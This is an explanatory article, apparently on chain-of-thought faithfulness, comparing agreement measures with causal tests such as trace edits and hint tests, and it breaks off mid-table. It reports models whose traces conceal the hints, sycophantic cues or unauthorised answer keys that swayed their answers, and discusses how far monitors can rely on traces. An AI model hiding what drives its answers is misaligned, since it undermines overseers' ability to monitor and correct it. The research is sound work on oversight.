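# Agreement Between Model Outputs and Causal Tests as Evidence of Reasoning Faithfulness

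## Reasoning traces, faithfulness and two ways to test for it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model can write a sensible derivation and still reach its answer in some other way, so anyone who relies on traces needs to check whether they are faithful. Agreement measures score whether the model's outputs, such as the trace and the answer, match. Causal tests change the trace, or the model's activations or weights, and record what happens to the answer.

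### What a trace is and why overseers read it

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get its answer, 30 cm.

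An ordinary model can produce a reasoning trace when a user prompts it to think step by step, while reasoning models are trained to write at length before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this difference matters to an overseer. Training pushes an ordinary model to make all its output, including prompted traces, look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers and typically shapes the trace only through its contribution to them. Its trace may therefore contain material that training has discouraged in the answers, such as a stated intention to misbehave.

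Reasoning traces are appealing largely because they may help people oversee AI systems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading traces as a promising approach when people cannot easily supervise a system's decisions directly. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, overseers typically have one frontier model monitor another, reviewing both its actions and the text in which it plans them. A monitor that finds a harmful plan in the trace can block the action or pass the case to a person.

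The transformer architecture, which nearly all frontier models use, also gives a reason to expect some of a model's reasoning to appear in its trace. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak and colleagues explain that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and takes it in again. A computation with enough sequential steps must therefore pass through the written text at some point. They also note that people may not be able to understand the text, and that other relevant reasoning may not be written down. The argument does not apply to questions that a model can answer in a single pass through its layers.

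Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's disclosure that the set of tasks its GPT-6 Astra model can complete without any trace "is greatly expanded". They list faithfulness as one of five conditions that monitoring by trace depends on. The other four are that the trace exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, that people can read it, that the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and that the trace adds something to what the actions show.

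People outside the company that developed a model often cannot see its reasoning trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI's reasoning models gave callers only a summary of the trace, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted the trace by default. A summary is a separate model output, and an outsider who has only the summary cannot edit the trace.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

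*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful interpretation of a neural network as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) applies the same definition to text that language models write about their own answers, including reasoning traces.

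Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, which is different from faithfulness. To illustrate the danger of confusing the two, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

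Barez and colleagues cite a smaller case, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of the model's internals found it combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When someone asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. That is a plausible account, and good arithmetic, but it leaves out the lookup. (The model wrote it after answering, so it is an explanation and not a trace. The same gap can open in a trace.)

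Faithfulness also differs from correctness. Barez and colleagues describe a trace for the triangle problem that gives the hypotenuse as 16, then adds a hypotenuse of 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. The answer, 30 cm, is right, but the written steps lead to 33 cm, so the 13 must have come from something outside the text. Now suppose a model really does add 25 and 144 wrongly, gets 196, takes the square root to get 14 and answers 31 cm. A trace that sets out those steps is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

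Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules for evaluation from these distinctions. Human judges should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because judges who don't know how the model works can only report what convinces them, and judges who already knew would not need the explanation. Tests also should not compare explanations with human-supplied correct labels, because overseers need to understand a model's mistakes as much as its successes. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model works.

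They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful a model's explanations are on a particular task or range of inputs. A trace might be a good guide to how a model does long division but a poor guide to how it classifies film reviews.

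Barez and colleagues set a more specific standard, under which a faithful trace gives a correct but simplified account of the causes at work and need not mention every internal computation. Its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and the trace must include all the critical causal factors. They add soundness, which requires the steps to follow the standards of correct reasoning, but concede that it is not a strict requirement because a model can itself reason badly. Soundness fits awkwardly with the other conditions, since a trace that left out the slip in the 31 cm case would be sounder but less faithful.

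### The causal picture and the bypass

None of these definitions explains how to observe a model's reasoning process. Researchers make the problem tractable by treating the question, the trace and the answer as three variables and asking which influences which. The question influences the trace, which the model writes in response to it, and the trace may influence the answer. The question may also influence the answer directly, without passing through the trace, a route called the bypass. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) illustrates the bypass with a misleading hint in the prompt. The model changes its answer to match the hint, but the trace stays nearly the same and does not mention the hint's influence.

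In an ordinary transformer the bypass is always available, because the model can draw on every earlier token, including the question, when it writes its answer. How much it uses the bypass can vary from task to task. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possibilities into four structures.

| Structure | Trace influences answer | Instruction influences answer directly | Interpretation |
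|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer through the trace |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The trace explains an answer that the model reaches separately |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | Both routes contribute |
| Isolation | No | No | The problem itself fixes the answer, or the answer is random |

Memorisation could explain isolation. Bao and colleagues use "instruction" to mean the task description, any worked examples and the wording of the question. Their tests vary these but keep the underlying problem the same, so an answer the model had memorised for that problem would not change. In the simpler picture of question, trace and answer, a memorised answer also bypasses the trace.

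In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) extend the scheme to reasoning models, which produce a long thinking stage and then explicit steps before the answer. They give each stage its own variable, because one might influence the answer when the other does not. They also expect real models to mix reasoning with explaining, so the four structures are best read as reference points.

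In statistical terms, the trace is a mediator between the question and the answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of mediation to divide the question's effect on the answer into an indirect effect, which passes through the trace, and a direct effect, which does not. A high direct effect means that the model's answer depends more on the problem than on the written steps.

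A trace can carry the prompt's whole effect on the answer and still mislead the reader. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line to the triangle prompt, stating that 5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm. The model copies the line into its last step and answers 32 cm without mentioning that the sum came from the prompt. A test for the bypass could find nothing wrong, because the false sum reaches the answer through the trace. Jia and colleagues allow for this by treating necessity (changing the trace changes the answer) and completeness (the trace captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer) as separate requirements.

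### Observing a match and intervening on the trace

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a simple rule determines the answer from the intermediate text. In one task, a model grades a student's answer to a chemistry question. It marks each of eight rubric items True or False, then gives a grade equal to the number marked True. If it marks seven items True, for example, it gives a grade of 7.

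Agreement here means that the total in the rubric matches the grade, which anyone can check by counting the entries. The finished page would look the same whether the model counted its own entries to get the grade, settled on a 7 from a first reading of the student's answer and filled in the rubric to suit, or judged the answer twice, once for the rubric and once for the grade, with the same result.

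In a causal test, the experimenter keeps the question and the student's answer the same, flips one rubric entry from True to False, and has the model continue from the point where it states the grade. The edited rubric implies a 6. If the model writes 6, the grade has changed as the rubric requires. If it writes 7 again, the grade did not follow the rubric on this occasion. A 5 would show that the edit had some effect, but not that the model counted the entries. Some tests therefore apply a strict criterion, flip-to-target, under which only the 6 would pass.

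Pearl's notation distinguishes the two procedures. Observation estimates P(answer | trace), the probability of an answer among cases where the model happened to write a given trace. Intervention estimates P(answer | do(trace)), the probability of that answer when someone puts the trace in place, regardless of what the model would have written. These can differ when the question influences both the trace and the answer. For example, across a class of students, rubrics with many True entries would tend to accompany high grades even if the model never consulted a rubric when grading, because good work would lead to both.

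Bao and colleagues note that a trace unconnected to the answer is hard to spot from the response alone unless the two visibly contradict each other. Jia and colleagues frame the general question as whether the trace is necessary for the answer, which nobody can establish from transcripts without altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

The terminology is not settled. Many papers call agreement between a model's outputs "consistency" or "self-consistency". Parcalabescu and Frank use "self-consistency" more broadly, even for tests that insert a mistake into the trace, because, they argue, such tests still compare outputs and never examine the model's internal workings. Their objection concerns what a test examines. A test that edits the trace is still an intervention, even if it records only outputs.

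"Self-consistency" is also the name of an unrelated method for improving accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) have a model produce many traces for the same question and take the most common answer. The vote compares only the answers, not the contents of the traces, so a model that used the bypass every time could still produce a unanimous vote.

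In the rubric example, what can an overseer conclude about how the model arrived at the grade if the entries and the grade match? And if someone flips an entry, what can the overseer conclude if the grade changes, or if it stays the same?

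## Measures that look for agreement between outputs

Counting the True entries is enough to measure agreement for the graded chemistry answer. Most traces have no such rule linking them to the answer, and researchers have devised other ways to check whether a model's outputs fit together. Some compare the trace with the answer. Others compare an explanation with the model's answers to slightly different questions. Still others estimate which words of the question influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation.

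### The trace and the final answer

Somov and colleagues turn the rubric check into a score for a whole dataset. For each item, the model writes an intermediate text m and an answer y, and a fixed rule C computes the answer that the text implies. The score is the share of the N items on which the two match:

F_ID = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(m) = y]

The term 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model whose grade matched its rubric on 83 of 100 student answers would score 0.83. The twelve models in the study scored from 0.28 to 0.92 on the grading task. The same formula works for fact-checking, where answers to sub-questions determine the verdict on a claim, and for code, where a step-by-step record of a program's variables determines its output.

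A low score doesn't show whether the model ignored its rubric or made a mistake adding up the entries. Somov and colleagues acknowledge that F_ID falls when a model has difficulty carrying out the rule, even if it does rely on the text.

For free-form traces, Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, compare stances instead. A stance is the conclusion that a piece of text supports, chosen from a fixed list such as the options in a multiple-choice question. They split each output into the reasoning, an optional explanation and the final answer, and have another language model, OpenAI's o3, extract the stance S of each part. For an earlier part u and a later part v, the continuity indicator is:

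ι(u, v) = 1 if S(u) = S(v), or if v identifies and justifies its departure from u; otherwise 0

The output is stance-consistent only if every transition scores 1. For example, if the trace supports a finding that a defendant is not liable but the final answer is "liable", the output fails. It would pass if the explanation before the answer attributed the change to an exception to the rule that was overlooked in the trace. Without this allowance, the measure would penalise a model for openly correcting itself.

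The score does not depend on whether the answer is right. It does depend heavily on the model that extracts the stances, so Han and colleagues checked that model against human annotators on 1,035 decisions. It achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.952 on stances and an accuracy of 93.8% on whether a later part identified a flaw. For faithfulness, they require both stance consistency and evidence that inserting contrary reasoning changes the evaluated model's reasoning or answer.

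### Answers with and without a trace

Another measure compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a trace, regardless of what the trace contains. Here agreement counts against the trace, because the model may not have needed it. If the model answers B directly and B again after 400 words of reasoning, the reasoning may have contributed nothing.

*CASE* gives a version of this comparison as a formula. *CASE* (2026) takes the model's original answer y, replaces every token of the trace with an ellipsis, and records the new answer, y_filler. The score over M questions is the share of answers that change:

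FT = (1/M) × Σ 1[y_filler ≠ y]

If 150 of 500 answers change, FT is 0.30. A related procedure, early answering, starts from an empty trace and restores it sentence by sentence. Both alter a trace the model has already written, so they are trace edits. Asking separately for a direct answer doesn't alter the original trace, but it gives weaker evidence, since the model may reach the same answer differently when it has to answer at once than when it can write.

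*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares answers with and without a trace only to select questions. It evaluates faithfulness on questions where the two answers agree, to avoid confusing the trace's effect on accuracy with its faithfulness. A simple with-and-without comparison would count the trace as unnecessary on exactly these questions.

### Explanations and behaviour on altered questions

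An explanation that correctly identifies what mattered to a model should fit the model's behaviour when the question changes. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) introduced a test of this kind, usually called counterfactual edits. A helper model searches for a short run of words that changes the evaluated model's answer when inserted into the question. The evaluated model then explains its new answer, and the test counts the explanation as unfaithful if it contains none of the inserted words.

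In one of their examples, the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral", since the premise does not give the man's height. When the helper changes "suit" to "blue suit", the model switches to "contradiction", which is reasonable. Its explanation, however, is that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of the colour that changed the answer.

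Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to small T5 models that they had trained to answer and explain. Using both the helper's insertions and random adjectives and adverbs, they found unfaithful explanations for up to 37%, 52% and 59% of the test questions in their three datasets. These figures don't measure overall unfaithfulness, because the search can miss insertions that would have exposed a bad explanation, and the test covers only the reasons for the altered answer. An insertion might also work indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the question, so an explanation that omits the inserted word could still be accurate. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not investigate them.

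The automatic version of the test looks for the exact inserted words, so it would count a paraphrase as an omission. A manual check of 800 instances found no paraphrases, though larger models write more freely than T5. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) replaces the trained helper with a GPT model prompted to write 20 insertions for each question, each adding an adjective or adverb.

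Atanasova and colleagues also ran the comparison in the opposite direction, building a new question from the reasons in the model's explanation. If those reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the model should give the same answer again. In one case, the model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first.

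*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed counterfactual simulatability, a broader test of an explanation than checking for a particular word. It tests whether a person who reads the explanation can predict the model's answers to other questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) developed this into Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), which measures how much the explanation improves such predictions.

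The procedure starts with a model answering a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explaining the answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question about another patient. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, then:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

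The baseline matters because a predictor can often do well by guessing that similar patients will get the same answer. Dividing by 1 − A_without expresses the gain as a share of the baseline's errors. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they fix a quarter of those errors, so NSG is 25%. A negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

The choice of similar questions also affects the result. If the questions differ too much, the predictor needs to know the model's other beliefs, and artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients. Mayne and colleagues therefore used real records that differed in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about health, business and ethics, all 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped the predictor more than explanations from other models that had given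 the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, since a generally sensible account of the case would not produce that advantage.

Some explanations misled every predictor, at a rate of about 6% to 9% for the frontier models listed and as high as 15% for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

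Most of these results concern explanations addressed to a user, but the measure also works on reasoning traces. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 29.8% to 38.4% for the traces of three reasoning models. It also shows that a score of 100% is often impossible. If a model gives answer A to a question on 60% of attempts, no predictor can be right more than 60% of the time on average. Because of this inconsistency, the highest possible NSG for these models was between 64% and 73%.

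NSG can therefore fall because a model's answers become less predictable, even if its traces look much the same. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained one model to reason more briefly, its NSG on diabetes predictions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The original model had based nearly every answer on the patient's glucose level. The retrained model still presented glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer reliably followed the patient's glucose level.

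The positive results may also depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave explanations from two Qwen models to five predictors and found that their predictions were no better than those made without the explanations. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors and hurt the stronger ones, because the new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because it used a different mix of tasks.

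### What influences the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced, compares how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the tokens of the question, and the payoff is the probability that the model gives to a particular output token. The contribution of token j is:

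φ_j = Σ w(S) × [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

S is a subset of the other tokens, val(S) is the probability when the model sees only that subset, and the weights w(S) average over every order in which the tokens could be added. A token's value is positive if it makes the output more likely and negative if it makes the output less likely. The number of subsets doubles with each added token, so in practice the calculation uses a random sample.

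Shapley values for different outputs are not on the same scale. CC-SHAP therefore divides each by the total size of all the contributions:

r_j = φ_j / Σ |φ_i|

These contribution ratios lie between −1 and 1. An explanation contains many tokens, each with its own set of ratios, so the method averages these sets to get one number for each token of the question. The answer and the explanation then have one list of numbers each, and CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

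Suppose only three words of a question matter. Their ratios are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 for the answer, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the explanation. The cosine similarity is about 0.64. Both outputs depend on the same words to some extent, but the answer depends mainly on the first and the explanation mainly on the second. Real scores tend to be lower. The averages that Parcalabescu and Frank report for reasoning traces range from −0.37 to 0.35, depending on the model and task.

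The method gives a graded score, shows which words account for a mismatch, and does not require anyone to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. It takes about four minutes per example. It also assumes that an explanation can be faithful only if the question's words contribute to it in much the same way as they do to the answer. This may not hold, because an explanation may devote several sentences to why a tempting option is wrong, and so draw heavily on words that did little to determine the answer.

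Other researchers compare concepts rather than words. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* identifies the concepts active inside the model for the prediction and for the trace, and measures how much the two sets overlap. One of its scores is the Jaccard index, the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either set. If each set has five concepts and they share three, the index is 3/7, or about 0.43. The paper describes such scores as correlational because the shared concepts may not have influenced the answer. It therefore adds a causal measure that removes those concepts from the activations.

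### The hint test

The hint test combines an intervention with an agreement check. The experimenter adds to the question a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue influenced it. The experimenter then checks whether the trace mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They told GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 which answer a user favoured, or showed them worked examples in which the answer was always A. In Parcalabescu and Frank's illustration, a model correctly works out 3! as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. When the user suggests that the answer is 3, the model writes that 3! = 3 and agrees, without mentioning the suggestion.

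Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for reasoning models, using six types of hint and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeats their design on a larger scale, reports the earlier study's main results, which were that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

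Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of the six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model's answer changed and the new answer was the hinted one, which is the flip-to-target criterion applied to an edit of the question. The faithfulness rate is:

rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

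The trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. Rates also differed greatly by type of hint.

| Hint | What the model reads | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer is right | 53.9% |
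| Metadata | Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These figures exclude the sixth hint, which moves the target answer to position A. That hint rarely worked and adds no text that the trace could refer to.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. The definition matters, since a second way of classifying the same answers gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

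Whether a model appears to acknowledge a hint also depends on which text the experimenter checks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) separates the trace from the text that the user sees, and finds that the visible text does not mention the hint in more than half of influenced answers. In 11.8% of cases, neither the trace nor the visible text mentions it.

A trace can mention a cue without revealing that the model decided to follow it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore apply a stricter standard. Their cues indicate a user's preferences, such as political views, and the trace must state an intention to tailor the answer to them. They use three rates:

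- The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of cued answers that follow the preference.
- The verbalized commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those answers whose trace states the intention.
- The unverbalized adoption rate (UAR) is the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without stating it, so UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

If half of a model's answers follow the cue and 40% of those have a trace that states the intention, UAR is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. An overseer needs to know both the VCR and how often the model follows cues, because a model with a low VCR produces few unacknowledged cases if it seldom follows cues, while a model with a moderate VCR can produce many if it follows them constantly.

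In all 15 open-weight models that Gema and colleagues tested, VCR was lower when the cue arrived through a tool, such as a retrieved email, than when the same text appeared in the user's message. It was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material instead of reading a summary. UAR was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for cues that came through a tool, depending on the model. Hint tests that put every cue in the user's message may therefore overstate how much an agent's traces disclose.

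Traces show the use of some other cues more often. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) used cues that a model has to decode, such as an arithmetic problem whose solution gives the answer. Across eleven models, traces tended to show the decoding even where the model could have done it without writing out the steps.

The intervention in a hint test shows that the cue influenced the answer, but not that the trace did. A model might mention the professor's opinion in its trace but still have chosen its answer directly from the question. Gema and colleagues make this point about VCR, which measures whether a trace reports a decision to act on the cue, not whether the trace produced the answer. Counterfactual edits work the same way, but use ordinary content instead of a hint.

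### Which tests count as causal

Parcalabescu and Frank classify almost all of these procedures, including trace edits, as tests of self-consistency because the procedures compare only outputs. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce matching answers and explanations with separate sets of parameters, or use the same parameters for both and contradict itself.

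They add that passing such a test is always provisional, because the next edit might reveal an inconsistency. They compare the tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, waiting for the story to break down. A test of faithfulness would be more like a lie detector, which records signs that the suspect cannot easily control. They also find that existing tests give widely different results for the same models and questions. They describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency too, though one that comes somewhat closer to the model's internal workings. *Position* (2026) likewise says that trace edits can be seen as a form of self-consistency.

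Other researchers classify trace edits as causal. Young describes the best-known edits, by Lanham and colleagues (2023), as causal because they intervene on the trace itself by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. Somov and colleagues divide the field into methods that work on a model's internals and methods that intervene on its reasoning, and put both trace edits and hint tests in the second group. Han and colleagues accept that text cannot reveal the full computation, but still call the effect of inserting contrary reasoning "causal influence".

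Trace edits can be called causal because if the question stays the same and the answer reliably changes with the edit, the edit caused the change. Researchers can establish this without looking inside the model, just as a drug trial can show that a treatment works before anyone knows how. Parcalabescu and Frank are right that the result leaves the internal process unknown. But "self-consistency" is a poor name for this kind of test, because it groups an experiment on the trace with a count of matching rubrics and grades.

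Classifying tests by what the experimenter changes separates these questions. Agreement measures leave the trace, activations and weights unchanged, while causal tests change at least one of them. The hint test is mixed because it changes the question given to the model but only checks the trace for a match.

| What the experimenter changes | Procedures | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F_ID, stance consistency | Whether the trace and the answer match |
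| The question | Counterfactual edits, NSG, CC-SHAP, hint tests | Whether the text fits the way the model responds to the question |
| The trace | Cutting, corrupting or replacing the text | Whether the answer depends on the text |
| The activations | Patching or removing internal states | Whether the answer depends on those states |
| The weights | Making the model unlearn the content of a step | Whether the answer depends on what the model has stored |

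CC-SHAP is in the second row because calculating Shapley values involves hiding parts of the question, although it was introduced as a measure that needs no edited inputs. Comparing answers with and without a trace also belongs in that row if the experimenter asks for a direct answer, but it belongs in the third row if the experimenter deletes a trace the model has written.

Some experiments span two rows. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint into the trace instead of the question. One such hint is an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The causal test is whether the model then leaves Einstein out of its answer, and the agreement check is whether it admits the reason for doing so. A model can pass either one while failing the other.

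## Why agreement alone cannot show that the trace produced the answer

When a model's grade matches its rubric, the model may or may not have reached the grade by counting the rubric's entries. Checking more rubrics would not tell us whether it did, if models that count and models that don't both kept producing matching grades.

### Two models with identical outputs

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which results wrap around to stay between 0 and 96. The model reads a question such as 2×9−19, writes a trace consisting of one intermediate step, 18−19, and gives the answer. Since 18−19 is −1, the answer modulo 97 is 96.

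Imagine two models that have mastered this task. The step-following model works out its answer from the step it has written. The step-skipping model writes the same step but works out its answer from the question. The argument that agreement cannot tell them apart runs as follows:

1. An agreement measure depends only on the questions and on what the model writes in response. Two models that write the same things get the same score, whatever the formula.
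2. Both models write the correct step and the correct answer to every question, so they write the same things.
3. The models differ only in how they would answer if some other step stood in place of the one they write.
4. Ordinary use never produces such a case, because both models always write the correct step.

So no agreement measure can distinguish the two models, however many questions it covers, but an intervention can. If an experimenter replaces 18−19 with 50−19, the step-following model answers 31 and the step-skipping model still answers 96.

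For any given question, any of 97 numbers could appear where the 18 does, and ordinary use shows how the model responds to only one of them. This problem also arises outside language models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what would happen under an intervention.

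The second premise is the easiest to challenge, because real models make mistakes. If a model writes 20−19 and still answers 96, it probably didn't use that step, and an observer can see this without editing anything. But a wrong step followed by a matching wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used the step. A model that misread the 9 as a 7 would write 14−19 and answer 92 whether it took the answer from the step or from its misreading of the question.

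### Two definitions of faithfulness

Wang and colleagues call the question e₁, the step e₂ and the answer e₃. The correct rule for getting from question to step is f₁, and the correct rule for getting from step to answer is f₂. Applying both rules in turn gives f(e₁) = f₂(f₁(e₁)). They then define faithfulness in two ways:

- **Consistency-based:** for every question e₁, the model writes the step f₁(e₁) and the answer f(e₁).
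- **Intervention-based:** for every question the model writes the step f₁(e₁), and for every pairing of a question with a step e₂, including pairs that do not belong together, it answers f₂(e₂).

Stepwise reasoning is the behaviour described in the second half of the interventional definition. In skip-step reasoning, its opposite, the model answers f(e₁) whatever step it is given.

A model that meets the interventional definition also meets the other one. If it always writes the correct step, and always calculates correctly from whatever step it finds, then its own steps and answers must be correct. The reverse does not hold, because the step-skipping model writes only correct chains but fails when someone changes the 18 to a 50.

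The implication depends on both definitions requiring correct arithmetic. This requirement makes the consistency-based definition stricter than the agreement measures described earlier, under which the trace and the answer only have to match. If a model writes 20−19 and answers 1, its trace and answer match, but Wang and colleagues would class the chain as unfaithful because the step is wrong.

### What small transformers learned from noisy data

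A model trained only on correct chains could learn to answer from the step, from the question, or from a mix of both, and all three would fit the training data perfectly. Wang and colleagues asked which a transformer would learn and whether errors in the data would change that.

Researchers trained three-layer models from scratch on two million chains. In a fraction ε₁ of the chains, they replaced one of the first two numbers in the question with a random number, and in a fraction ε₂ they replaced the first number in the step. They never changed the original answer, so a corrupted question or step pointed to the wrong answer. With ε₁ at 1% and ε₂ at 10%, a model that follows the step can be right about 90% of the time, and one that calculates from the question about 99%.

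Two scores measured unfaithfulness. The reasoning inconsistency ratio is the share of chains with a wrong step that still reach the right answer. The non-flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer stays the same after an experimenter replaces the number in a reasoning step with a random one.

Without noise, both scores were close to zero. The models had learned to follow the step, although the data did not require it. As ε₂ rose, both scores stayed low up to a threshold that depended on ε₁, then climbed steeply together. In this task, an observational measure and a causal test agreed across a wide range of models.

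That match is partly due to the choice of score. The inconsistency ratio counts only chains in which the model itself gets a step wrong, and such a step is similar to the experimenter's edit, except that it occurs naturally. The two perfect models never produce these chains.

Wang and colleagues attribute the threshold to a preference for simple rules. Answering from the step takes one operation and answering from the question takes two, so a model uses the step until skipping it improves accuracy enough. To test this, they made the questions harder, with three operations instead of two. The models then began skipping the steps only at higher noise levels.

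A single model could also change its method during training. With 1% noise in the questions (ε₁) and 10% in the steps (ε₂), it first learned the format and then followed the step, reaching about 90% accuracy. In the mixed phase that followed, it answered correctly when the question and the step implied the same answer, but spread its guesses almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they conflicted. Finally, it learned to skip the step, and accuracy rose to about 99%. When the questions were noisier than the steps, the model settled on following the step.

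The mixed phase shows why the strict flip-to-target criterion matters. Changing 18−19 to 50−19 usually changes the answer of a model in this phase, but the new answer is 31 only about once in 97 attempts. A test that counted any change would wrongly classify the model as following the step.

An edit can also leave the answer unchanged even when the model follows every step. Wang and colleagues used questions of the form (a−b)×c, with steps of the form d×c, and singled out values of c that offer a shortcut, such as zero. On those questions, replacing d had less effect on the answer, which they attribute to the model skipping steps. But when c is zero, a model that followed every step would also keep answering 0, so an edit is informative only if the new step implies a different answer.

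These models were tiny and trained only to predict the next token, and Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. The experiments show that agreement and causal reliance can occur together, and that the quality of the training data can determine whether a model uses its steps. They do not show how often agreement and causal reliance occur together in large models.

### How far each result should move belief

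Evidence supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the trace is used) / P(result if the trace is bypassed)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged. The probabilities in the next table are invented for illustration, and the last column is calculated for an overseer who starts out 50% confident that the model uses its trace.

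| Result | Probability if used | Probability if bypassed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
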